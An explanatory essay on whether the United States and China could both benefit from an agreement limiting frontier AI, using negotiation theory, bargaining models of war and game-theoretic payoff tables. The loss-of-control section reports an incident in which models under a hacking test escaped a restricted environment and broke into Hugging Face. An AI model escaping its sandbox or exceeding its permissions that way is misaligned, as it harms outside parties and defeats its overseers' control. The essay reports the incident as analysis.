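# Whether the United States and China could both gain from an agreement limiting frontier AI

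## The two AI powers and the idea of a zone of possible agreement

Frontier AI means the most capable artificial intelligence systems that developers have built or are training at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. Both governments count on the technology for wealth and military strength. In 2026, more than a thousand people who work on it asked the US government to back an international effort to slow its development.

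An agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI is possible only if each government expects to do at least as well under it as it would in a race, with both countries advancing frontier AI as fast as they can. Negotiation theorists call the set of terms that meet this kind of condition the zone of possible agreement. The zone can be wide, narrow or empty.

### Frontier AI and the countries that build it

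Today's frontier systems are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These abilities come from training rather than line-by-line programming. Developers run huge amounts of data through specialised chips and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. The main physical ingredient is compute, meaning both the chips and the calculations they perform. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A leading model in January can be ordinary by December, and engineers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of compute, so a limit that looks strict when two governments sign it may be loose two years later.

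Few countries can pay for frontier AI at scale. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* calculates that the two countries also account for nearly all the training compute in Epoch's database of notable models, though the database covers only a selection of models and many of them have no published compute figure.

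China has roughly a seventh of America's compute, but its models are closer to America's than that gap suggests. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on its index, according to the software developer and blogger Willison. That was three fewer than the best American model at the time and two more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On that measure at least, the two countries are close enough for each to worry about the other.

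Neither the United States nor China can halt frontier AI development alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough numbers from people who want a halt (all four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far smarter than humans as a threat to human survival). But they explain why most proposals begin with these two governments. Scher and colleagues expect that once Washington and Beijing agreed, they could use pressure and benefits to bring in nearly every other country. If that is wrong, a deal would be worth less to both, because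 each would be holding back while a third country advanced.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. Misuse means people deliberately causing harm with a system that does what they ask, for example in a cyberattack or in making a biological weapon. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) describes an incident resembling loss of control that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. The company was testing the hacking skills of several models, one of them unreleased and more capable than anything it sold, in a closed environment with restricted internet access. The models used a great deal of compute to find a way onto the open internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to solve the test problem. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term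 "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and this incident fell short of that because OpenAI could investigate and tighten its safeguards afterwards. Experts disagree about how likely the full scenario is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

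The distinction matters for bargaining because the two governments share only some of these risks. A runaway system from an American laboratory could do damage in China, and vice versa, so each government has a stake in how carefully the other's companies work. Criminals or terrorists with a powerful hacking tool also threaten both. But neither government will readily give up such a tool for its own military, even if it fears the other's military having it, because getting it first is a large part of what the race is about.

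### What counts as a limit

A limit on frontier AI, unlike a dialogue, requires a government to stop its developers from doing something they would otherwise do. One form is a cap on training compute, whose effect depends on where it is set. Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of training compute) and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. A cap of 10²⁴ would therefore amount to a halt, an agreed stop to advances in frontier capability for a fixed time or until some condition is met. A cap a thousand times higher might not restrict any developer for a while.

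Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better algorithms raise capability even when compute stays constant. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes companies that are barred from frontier research but may, for example, still serve their existing models.

Pacing, a milder option, means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. In the open letter behind the 2026 campaign, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international efforts of this kind. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that the letter does not define the mechanism. This is a serious gap because a government cannot put a value on a slowdown of unknown size.

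Release rules govern who may use a finished model but do not restrict training. The United States imposed such a rule domestically in June 2026, when it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market for several weeks because it feared hackers would use them to find and exploit software flaws. Such rules can help limit misuse, but they would have done little about the Hugging Face break-in, where one of the models involved had not been released.

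A dialogue would commit the two countries to much less than an agreement to limit frontier AI. After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The announcement does not restrict training runs, and some supporters of the talks want to keep it that way. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, from a free-market think tank in Washington, favours crisis channels and shared discussion of risks because they would not constrain American AI, and warns against moving toward enforceable limits that would let other countries catch up. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise objects to treating talks about reducing risk as arms control negotiations.

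Even the Center for American Progress, which wants pacing on the agenda, asked the two governments for five things, none of which would change the speed of development: an emergency line for AI incidents, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group, open publication of safety research, and a joint presidential statement. Some of these might help prepare for a limit, which would be hard to agree on without a definition of the threat. But a government gives up so little by talking that its willingness to talk is weak evidence about what it would accept in a treaty.

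### The sale of a piano

Suppose someone is selling a piano. A dealer has offered 90, so the seller will take no less than 90 from anyone else. A private buyer could get an equally good piano elsewhere for 100, so will pay at most 100 for this one.

Selling to the dealer is the seller's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, a term Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced in their negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* (1981). It means the best course of action open to a party if the talks fail. The value of that action to the party is its reservation value, and therefore the least it will accept from a deal. Here the seller will accept no less than 90 and the buyer will pay no more than 100. Any price between them leaves both at least as well off as walking away, so the zone of possible agreement is 10 wide. At a price of 93, the seller gains 3 and the buyer gains 7. The gains add up to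 10 at any price in the zone, so haggling only determines how the two parties divide them.

Now the dealer raises the offer to 105. The seller's minimum is now 105 and the buyer's maximum is still 100, so no zone of possible agreement remains. The sale fails because any price would leave at least one of them worse off than no sale, not because either is being stubborn. Goodwill and clever negotiating can't change that while they are trading only the piano and cash.

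Adding something else to the trade might create a zone of possible agreement. Suppose the buyer owns a lamp that is worth 8 to the seller and only 1 to the buyer. If the buyer includes the lamp, the seller will accept 97 in cash instead of 105, and the buyer will pay up to 99 instead of 100, which creates a zone of 2. In talks about AI, chips or tariff cuts could serve as a side payment, which is something of value outside the AI limits, given to make the limits acceptable.

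### From the piano to two states

Negotiators of a deal on frontier AI would have to settle how much training to allow, for how long, who inspects whose data centres, what to do about other countries, and what else the two sides would exchange. The two sides' obligations need not match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company, working with the US government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China, fearing that its rival will soon have superintelligence, threatens war. The two sides then agree to terms that bind mostly the Americans. China monitors US development to check that it stays slow, and perhaps also receives the previous generation of AI models. Because continuing to race now carries a risk of nuclear war, the American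 reservation value drops, and terms that would have been absurd for Washington before the threat can lie within the zone of possible agreement.

The piano seller knew what the dealer would pay. Governments can only estimate, so they have to compare expected values, weighing each possible outcome by its probability. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper about pausing frontier AI, writes the value of a race to one country like this:

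value of racing = (1 − *p*) × (*Y* + *s* × *Z*) − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, *Y* is the value of survival apart from power, *Z* is the additional value of strategic control, *s* is the share of that control the country expects to hold, and *c* is the cost of development. The same formula applies to a joint pause, with a smaller chance of catastrophe and a smaller cost. In Gan's example, *Y* is 1, *Z* is 4, and each country expects half the control either way. Racing carries a 40% chance of catastrophe and costs 0.8, while pausing carries a 10% chance and costs 0.2. The race is then worth 1.0 to each country and the pause 2.5. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the choice of *Y* and *Z*, so the example shows how the comparison works but not which option is better for the real governments.

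A piano seller can sue a buyer who takes the instrument and doesn't pay, but no court can make a nuclear power keep its word. Each side therefore has to work out in advance what the terms are worth given that the other may cheat, and how much of that value monitoring would use up. In Gan's model, a country joins only if the pause is still better for it than the race after subtracting the burden of monitoring. The pause brings each country a gain of 1.5, so inspections that took away 1.6 would more than cancel it.

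The condition can now be exact. Let *t* stand for a complete set of terms that both governments could actually carry out. A zone of possible agreement exists if there is at least one such *t* for which

*V*(US, *t*) ≥ *R*(US) and *V*(China, *t*) ≥ *R*(China),

where *V* is the value a country expects from those terms, after allowing for cheating and the cost of monitoring, and *R* is the value it expects from racing. The same terms have to satisfy both lines. Nobody has to compare American gains with Chinese ones, because each country measures both sides of its own line in its own units.

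An agreement should also be compared with a race that both countries run. This comparison is easily confused with the question of whether one country should pause alone. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is a good reason not to pause alone, but it leaves open what he would think of a pause that China had joined and that American inspectors could check.

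### Beliefs set the reservation value

Every term in the condition is an expectation, and each government forms its own. A government that wrongly thinks it is about to win will refuse terms that would have served it well, and this blocks an agreement just as it would if the government were right. The table below changes only the beliefs in Gan's formula, to show how much the result depends on them. The first row is Gan's case. The joint pause, with control split evenly, is worth 2.5 in every row.

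| Share of control the country expects from racing | Chance of catastrophe it sees in racing | Value of racing | Prefers the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 40% | 1.00 | Yes |
| One half | 15% | 1.75 | Yes |
| Nine tenths | 40% | 1.96 | Yes |
| Nine tenths | 15% | 3.11 | No |

With these numbers, a country prefers racing to pausing only if it both expects more than half the prize and thinks the race is fairly safe. Even a country that is sure of winning prefers the pause if it thinks the race is dangerous. Other values of *Y* and *Z* would change these thresholds, but the two beliefs would still reinforce each other, because control is valuable only to a country that survives to use it.

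Even the confident country in the last row might accept a deal that set how control is divided, if it got at least 67%. That would leave 33% for a rival with the beliefs in the first row, which in this example is worth about 1.9, well above the 1.0 the rival expects from racing. So a zone of possible agreement exists, though an even split lies outside it. But if the rival is equally confident, each country demands at least 67%, and no terms would satisfy both. The zone is then empty even though at least one country must be wrong, since they cannot both end up with nine tenths of the control.

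### What the zone leaves out

A deal inside the zone need not be fair. A price of 91 for the piano and the 67–33 split are both inside it. The two governments could also agree on terms that suit them but leave other countries exposed to much of the danger. The best deal for the world may even lie outside the zone. Scher and colleagues concede that the halt they propose would give up useful AI, surrender the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think the halt is worth these drawbacks because they believe the race could end in human extinction. A US administration that considers extinction much less likely could agree with them about every drawback and still reject the halt.

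The existence of a zone does not mean that anyone will sign. Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that binding, enforceable agreements are probably not possible right now, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist. Both judgements are about present politics, and both could be right even if a zone exists, because governments can miss a deal that would have served them, for instance through bluffing or mistrust. Carnegie suggests "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes progress on safety separately. If this work succeeds, having no deal becomes less dangerous, so both reservation values rise and the zone for a binding limit may shrink. A narrow zone can therefore be a sign of progress on safety, and the possibility of narrowing it is hardly a reason to avoid the work.

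Whether Washington and Beijing could both gain from a limit on frontier AI depends on danger, power, doctrine, money and enforcement. The shared gain comes from reducing the danger of racing, so it depends on how great that danger is and how much of it a limit would remove. Each side's view of a deal also depends on who it believes is ahead and who it thinks would win. Security doctrine determines how much a government values control over its rival relative to its other goals, and whether it counts the rival's gain as its own loss. The financial considerations are the income that a limit would cost and whatever the two could trade to make up for it. Even if both would otherwise prefer a deal to the race, the difficulty of enforcing it can cancel out the gain.

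## No zone, a hidden zone and an unenforceable zone

If American and Chinese negotiators talk for a year and sign nothing, an outsider will find it hard to tell why. The piano sale could fail in three ways. There may be no price that both sides would accept. There may be such a price, but the seller, who would take 90, insists on 102, while the buyer, who would pay 100, claims that 88 is the limit. Or they may agree on 95, but the buyer wants the piano before paying, the seller wants the money before delivering, and no court can hold either of them to the agreement.

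The formal condition for a zone already subtracts what each side expects to lose from cheating, so it treats the sale without a court as having no zone. To find out what went wrong, we can add those losses back and ask which terms both governments would accept if each were sure the other would comply. If there are none, the zone is empty. If there are some, the enforceable zone is the part that remains once the parties have to deter cheating and pay for monitoring. The remedies also differ. Inspectors can't help if the governments want incompatible things, and a mediator can get them to reveal their true positions but can't make them keep a promise.

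### Why a costly conflict usually leaves room for a deal

Fearon (*Rationalist Explanations for War*, 1995) asked why states fight when both know that fighting is expensive. Suppose two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do at least as well with any split that gives each side between $30 and $70. That range is $40 wide, the sum of the two sides' costs. In general, if state A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*(A) and *c*(B), as fractions of the stake, A's share can lie anywhere from *p* − *c*(A) to *p* + *c*(B). Better odds for A move the range in its favour without changing its width, which depends only on the costs.

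The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory and both states know it, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the two states can divide the stake finely. Fearon considers these assumptions undemanding and concludes that rational states almost never face a true deadlock.

That conclusion carries over to AI only in part. A peace settlement can copy the expected result of a war and avoid the destruction. But racing also produces benefits such as income, medicines and weapons, which a halt would delay. A zone is therefore guaranteed only if the danger and waste of racing outweigh the benefits of extra speed. If both governments put the danger at 1% and expected great wealth from speed, the zone for a halt could be empty even without bluffing or mistrust. A limit on only the riskiest training runs might still suit them, since they would give up less.

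Conflicting forecasts can eliminate the range of deals that both states prefer to war, as they did for the two confident rivals in Gan's example. If each state is certain of winning the $100, each values war at $80, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. But Fearon argues that rational states would reach the same estimate if they pooled their information, and would then find a range. An explanation of war therefore has to show why they don't pool it.

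### Why each side bluffs

Even a state that wants to avoid war has reason to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight, because it also wants good terms. In Fearon's model, a state chooses how much to seize from a rival without knowing how much the rival would lose by fighting. Seizing more brings a larger gain if the rival gives in, but makes war more likely. Letting the rival announce in advance what it would fight over changes nothing, because any rival, weak or strong, would make whichever announcement led the state to seize the least. In July 1914 Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

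A signal is more believable when it requires a sacrifice that a bluffing state might not make. But some of these signals, such as mobilising troops, raise the risk of the war that both sides want to avoid.

Sometimes a state can't reveal its strength even though it would gain from doing so. Just before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. Russia had no reason to take Japan's word for this, and explaining the war plan would have helped Russia counter it. A government with an unreleased AI model has a similar problem, since proof of what the model can do may also show the rival what to build.

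### How many good deals secrecy can cost

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, measured this loss in a simple setting, where one seller has one object to sell to one buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other. The two values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A zone exists when the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, which happens half the time.

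They then looked for the best possible procedure. It could use any sequence of offers, or a mediator to whom both traders report in confidence, as long as either trader could refuse to take part and no outsider added money. No such procedure produces every worthwhile deal. The best one produces a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. On a square with the seller's value along one side and the buyer's along the other, those cases fill a triangle with two sides of length 3/4. Its area is ½ × ¾ × ¾ = 9/32, or about 28%. Worthwhile deals fill half the square, so the traders miss almost 44% of them.

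In one procedure that does this well, the buyer and seller each write down a price and, if the buyer's is higher, trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value *c* asks for ⅔*c* + ¼, and a buyer with value *v* offers ⅔*v* + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.5 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.58 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade. They would have traded if both had written down their true values, but a trader who always did that would get worse terms in the sales that go through anyway.

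The deals that traders miss are the ones with small gains. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, puts the expected gain at 9/64, against a maximum of 1/6, so the traders capture about 84% of the available value. If both governments stood to gain enormously from a limit, bluffing alone would therefore be less likely to prevent it. Crawford also shows that in the written-price procedure, traders who are too optimistic about the other's offer hold out for too much and reach a deal in only 12.5% of cases. Traders who are too pessimistic bargain less hard than they should, so they reach a deal in about 35% of cases, compared with 28% when beliefs are accurate.

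None of these percentages is a forecast for a treaty. The theorem applies only when there is doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile. If even the most reluctant buyer would pay more than any seller could want, a fixed price in between always works. Ohio State University's lecture notes on the theorem add that it assumes the traders cannot prove their values to each other, and that the result changes if each owns half the object at the start. Neither then knows whether they will end up buying or selling, so the temptations to overstate and understate its value cancel out, and a procedure exists that completes every worthwhile trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) also finds that full efficiency is possible under different assumptions about how traders value money. As in the theorem, though, Washington and Beijing could both negotiate competently and still fail to reach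 a deal when a zone exists.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Bargaining can also fail when nobody is hiding anything. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot, and threatening to retaliate later doesn't help because the victim would be dead.

In the $100 example, suppose a surprise attack wins 75% of the time. Attacking first is then worth $75 − $20 = $55, so each state needs at least $55 to leave the other alone. Together they need $110, but there is only $100 to share. An even split is still in the zone, because both states prefer $50 to the $30 they expect from an open war, but it is outside the enforceable zone because each could get more by attacking first.

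Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces this and several other failures to large, rapid shifts in power. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and will have an 80% chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60% of the remaining 80, or 48 a year. If it waits, it can get at most 100 this year and 36 a year after that, because the rising state could then expect 64 from a war and will accept no less. A declining state that cares enough about the future therefore fights now.

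A permanent even split would have been better for both, since each would get 50, more than the 48 and 32 they expect from fighting today. But the rising state would have reason to break that promise next year, when it could get 64 by fighting. Under Powell's general condition, bargaining fails when the shift in what one side could get by fighting exceeds the surplus saved by avoiding a fight. Here the shift is 32 (from 32 to 64) and the surplus is 20.

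A country approaching a decisive advantage in AI is an extreme case of a rising state, and its rival would have little reason to trust a promise to use that advantage gently. But Fearon points out that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because this removes the rival's reason to attack. A limit on frontier AI could work the same way by preventing the shift in power, so the rival would not have to rely on promises about what happens afterward. The limit would have to hold, because a secret breakout would start the shift again.

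The limit itself might also shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. War followed. An American government might similarly fear that a halt would let China catch up and then bargain from a stronger position. In the model Powell analyses, though, if power changes smoothly with each concession, the result is a series of small concessions and no war. War requires a sudden jump in power. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a jump of about 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to guarantee war between sufficiently patient states. Small, staged limits are therefore easier to trust if AI capability turns into power gradually than if one more training run could be decisive.

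### Is a decisive advantage indivisible?

Only one of two countries can be able to impose its will on the other, so a decisive advantage seems impossible to share. Fearon accepts that when a stake cannot be divided, there could in principle be no settlement acceptable to both sides, as in the dispute before the Franco-Prussian War over which prince should take the Spanish throne. But states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, take turns, or draw lots.

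Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. Fighting over an indivisible prize gives each side a chance of winning it but harms both, so both would do better with a lottery at the same odds. In Gan's example, strategic control is worth 4, so a fair coin toss for it is worth 2 to each country before the toss, without the cost or danger of a race. The obstacle is commitment, because the loser can ignore the result and start racing. The argument also requires both sides to agree on their odds of winning a race. If each country expected to win nine times in ten, both would reject a fair coin toss.

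The Spanish throne had to go to someone, but two governments could agree to prevent either side from gaining a decisive advantage in AI while still sharing the income and medicines it brings. So I don't think the advantage being indivisible is a reason to believe the zone is empty.

### Can a better search help when there is no zone?

If negotiators keep failing, it is natural to suggest a better search, with more drafts, better mediators or software that compares thousands of packages. The argument that this cannot help when the zone is empty runs as follows:

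1. The set of terms that the two governments could carry out stays the same throughout.
2. The value that each government puts on those terms, and on having no deal, also stays the same.
3. No terms in the set are worth at least as much to both governments as having no deal.
4. A search only picks out terms from the set.
5. Neither government accepts terms that it values less than having no deal.

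It follows that no search will end in a deal, and a perfect search would only reveal the failure sooner. The argument is valid, so objections have to target its premises.

One objection is that negotiators often discover what they are bargaining about as they go. This idea is central to negotiation analysis, a field that Howard Raiffa's *The Art and Science of Negotiation* (1982) and David Lax and James Sebenius's *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986) helped to establish. *Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius 1983) shows that adding issues or parties can create a zone, though it can also shrink or destroy one. Suppose the owner of a risky business wants 90 for it and a more cautious buyer values it at 80. If the buyer brings in three equally cautious partners, each of the four carries only a quarter of the risk, and by Sebenius's formula they might together value the business at 95.

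Even a disagreement can make new terms possible. Suppose one government thinks a dangerous capability is near and the other thinks it is far off. They could agree to a halt that begins only when an agreed test detects that capability. The sceptical government would expect to give up little by accepting this, while the worried government would gain a protection it values.

Whether this defeats the argument depends on what the set in premise 1 contains. If it contains only limits on AI, adding chips or tariffs enlarges the set, and the argument no longer applies. If it contains every possible package from the start, premise 3 was false, and the zone existed before anyone thought of the right package. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, accepts that nothing could be "added" to a bargain if someone had listed every issue and party at the outset,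 but objects that assuming such a list excludes by definition much of what negotiators do. He gives President Eisenhower's linking of the Suez crisis to monetary policy as one example of a connection that people had not foreseen.

Because the zone covers whole packages, including side payments, the objection leaves the argument valid but makes premise 3 very hard to establish. A dozen rejected drafts about compute caps would be little evidence about a package that also includes trade.

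Shared evidence affects premise 2. If joint tests convinced a confident country that the race was more dangerous than it had thought, they could create a zone, and a search that included such tests would do more than premise 4 allows. But evidence can also eliminate a zone, for instance by showing that racing is safer than both countries had feared. Powell notes that as Britain learned more about Hitler's aims in 1939, it became more certain that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy.

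Cheaper monitoring changes premise 1 when it lets governments carry out terms that nobody could check before. It changes premise 2 when it lowers the cost of terms they could already check. In Gan's example, cutting the cost of inspections from 1.6 to 1.0 would turn a net loss of 0.1 from pausing into a gain of 0.5. Someone has to develop those cheaper inspections, since redrafting the same treaty won't produce them.

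So evidence and monitoring change the argument's premises without refuting it, and linkage either does the same or shows that the zone was never empty. Searching still makes sense when nobody knows whether a zone exists, because a single set of terms that both governments accept would prove that it does. A failed search would prove that no zone exists only if it covered every package and both governments were honest about what they would accept, and they have good reasons not to be.

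## Is mutual restraint better than racing for each side?

An agreement to limit frontier AI needs at least one set of terms that each government values as highly as racing. The obvious candidate is a joint pause, in which both countries stop advancing their best systems for a time. Several researchers have modelled the choice between pausing and racing, and nearly all find conditions under which a pause benefits both countries. But in most of these models, pausing is better than racing because of the payoffs the modeller chose, so their similar findings are weaker evidence than they appear.

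### Four outcomes and three games

If each country can only pause or race, each faces four possible outcomes. Both countries may pause (restraint), or both may race. A country may also race while its rival pauses (breakout), or pause while its rival races (waiting). How a country ranks these outcomes determines which game it is playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country most prefers to race while its rival holds back. Its second choice is mutual restraint, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back while its rival races. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. If both reason this way, they both race, even though both would have preferred mutual restraint.

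In a trust game, each country's first choice is for both to pause, followed by racing while the other pauses, both racing, and pausing while the other races. Each country wants to pause if it is confident that the other will, and to race if it isn't. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

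In a deadlock game, a country prefers a joint race to mutual restraint, so it would reject a pause even if inspectors could guarantee its rival's compliance.

If the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, both countries prefer mutual restraint to racing, so a zone of possible agreement exists by definition. People often use the label to explain why an agreement is hopeless, but each country's temptation to cheat only affects how much of that zone is enforceable. Deadlock, in which a country prefers the race to mutual restraint, rules out a joint pause even if only one country is in that position, unless its rival can make up the difference with a side payment.

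Players race in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, and in a trust game without trust, so we can't tell which game the United States and China are in just from seeing them race. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan tries to explain why the two countries are accelerating their AI investment while acknowledging that the technology could cause a global catastrophe. Tan describes the race as a preemption game, in which each player moves early for fear that the other will move first. If Tan is right, the two countries are racing out of fear, and both governments might still prefer a pause.

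### From careless racers to a trust dilemma

This line of modelling began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams compete to build the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Each team decides how careful to be, and care lowers the chance of disaster but slows the team down. Teams skimp on safety more when they are hostile to each other and, less obviously, when they know more about each other's progress. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) points out that this model leaves out the incentives behind the decision to invest. The model assumes every team is already building, so it can't show whether the teams would prefer that everyone stop.

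The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing is a mistake even if both assumptions are true.

One reason to prefer restraint is that racing could lead to war. A nuclear-armed country that expects to lose its deterrent once its rival builds superintelligence has a motive to attack the rival's data centres first. It would hold back if it failed to grasp what superintelligence meant, but then there would be no reason to race. It would also hold back if it didn't know about the project, but such a huge project is unlikely to stay secret. If it held back because it thought it could still win, the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

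Racing also risks loss of control. A system that can overwhelm any military can also overwhelm the state that built it, and it would have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage, leaving little time to develop controls. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power within their own country, which could end American democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country would rather nobody built superintelligence than build it first. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both refrain, 2 if it builds alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other builds. This is a trust game, in which each country does best by refraining if the other refrains and by racing if the other races. They also describe an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China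 will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance. It considers those outcomes equally bad, so it builds. By the same reasoning, an agreement that cut the 20% to below 10% would lead it to abstain.

The claim that any "non-negligible" danger is enough for both countries to prefer restraint holds only if survival is all they care about. A government that also wants to win the race, or wants the wealth that superintelligence might bring, has to weigh those gains against the danger. The threat to democracy also matters less to the Chinese government, although the Communist Party might fear a company or faction that gained control of such a system.

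*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, compares breakout with restraint using a formula. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, *W* the gain from winning and *D* the damage from a catastrophe, with restraint counting as zero. Breakout is better than restraint if (1 − *q*) × *W* is greater than *q* × *D*. The prisoner's dilemma therefore turns into a trust game once *q* passes *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equal.

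*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also assumes that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. An evenly matched race then has an average payoff of zero, which the danger makes negative, so mutual restraint is always better. The paper mentions in a footnote that if losing is less bad than winning is good, low levels of danger can produce deadlock, where both sides prefer racing to mutual restraint. It treats this case as uninteresting, but the case matters most for whether any agreement could benefit both sides.

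Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −4, catastrophe −90 and mutual restraint 0. A safe race with even odds is then worth 3 to each country on average. If *q* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, each country prefers racing to mutual restraint when 3 × (1 − *q*) is greater than 90 × *q*, or when *q* is below about 3%. The countries are therefore in deadlock up to 3%, in a prisoner's dilemma from 3% to 10%, and in a trust game above 10%. If losing were worth −8 instead, deadlock would end at about 1%. So the worse a government thinks losing would be, the more reason it has to welcome a pause that its rival will keep, because the pause removes the risk of losing.

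### The payoffs in Gan's model

The racing formula in Gan's paper on pausing frontier AI is one of four, one for each outcome:

- restraint: *C* = (1 − *p*₀)(*Y* + *sZ*) − *d*
- breakout: *T* = (1 − *p*₁)(*Y* + *Z*) − *c*
- racing: *R* = (1 − *p*₂)(*Y* + *sZ*) − *c*
- waiting: *S* = (1 − *p*₁)*Y* − *d*

As before, *Y* is the value of survival apart from power, *Z* is the additional value of strategic control, and *s* is the share of control the country expects if neither side gets ahead by cheating. Developing AI at full speed reduces a country's payoff by *c*, and pausing reduces it by *d*. The chance of catastrophe is *p*₀ if neither country advances, *p*₁ if one does and *p*₂ if both do. If one country breaks out while the other waits, the first gets all the control.

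The baseline is the earlier example (*Y* = 1, *Z* = 4, *s* = ½, *c* = 0.8, *d* = 0.2, *p*₀ = 10%, *p*₂ = 40%) with a *p*₁ of 20% added. That gives:

- *C* = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- *T* = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- *R* = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- *S* = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Gan models the choice as a prisoner's dilemma, and so assumes from the start that each side does better under mutual restraint than under mutual racing. The gain from restraint, *C* − *R*, is (*p*₂ − *p*₀)(*Y* + *sZ*) + (*c* − *d*). Both terms are positive whatever the other numbers are, because Gan requires racing to be more dangerous and more expensive than pausing. In the baseline, lower danger contributes 0.9 to the gain and saved development costs contribute 0.6. The model is useful for working out how much monitoring a deal would need, but it assumes that both countries want one.

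The table below starts from the baseline and makes one change at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Restraint | Breakout | Racing | Waiting | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| One country racing alone is as dangerous as two (40%) | 2.50 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 | Trust game |
| Strategic control is worth 1 instead of 4 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | Pausing is best whatever the rival does |
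| A joint pause costs each country 1.6 in delayed benefits | 0.90 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Deadlock |

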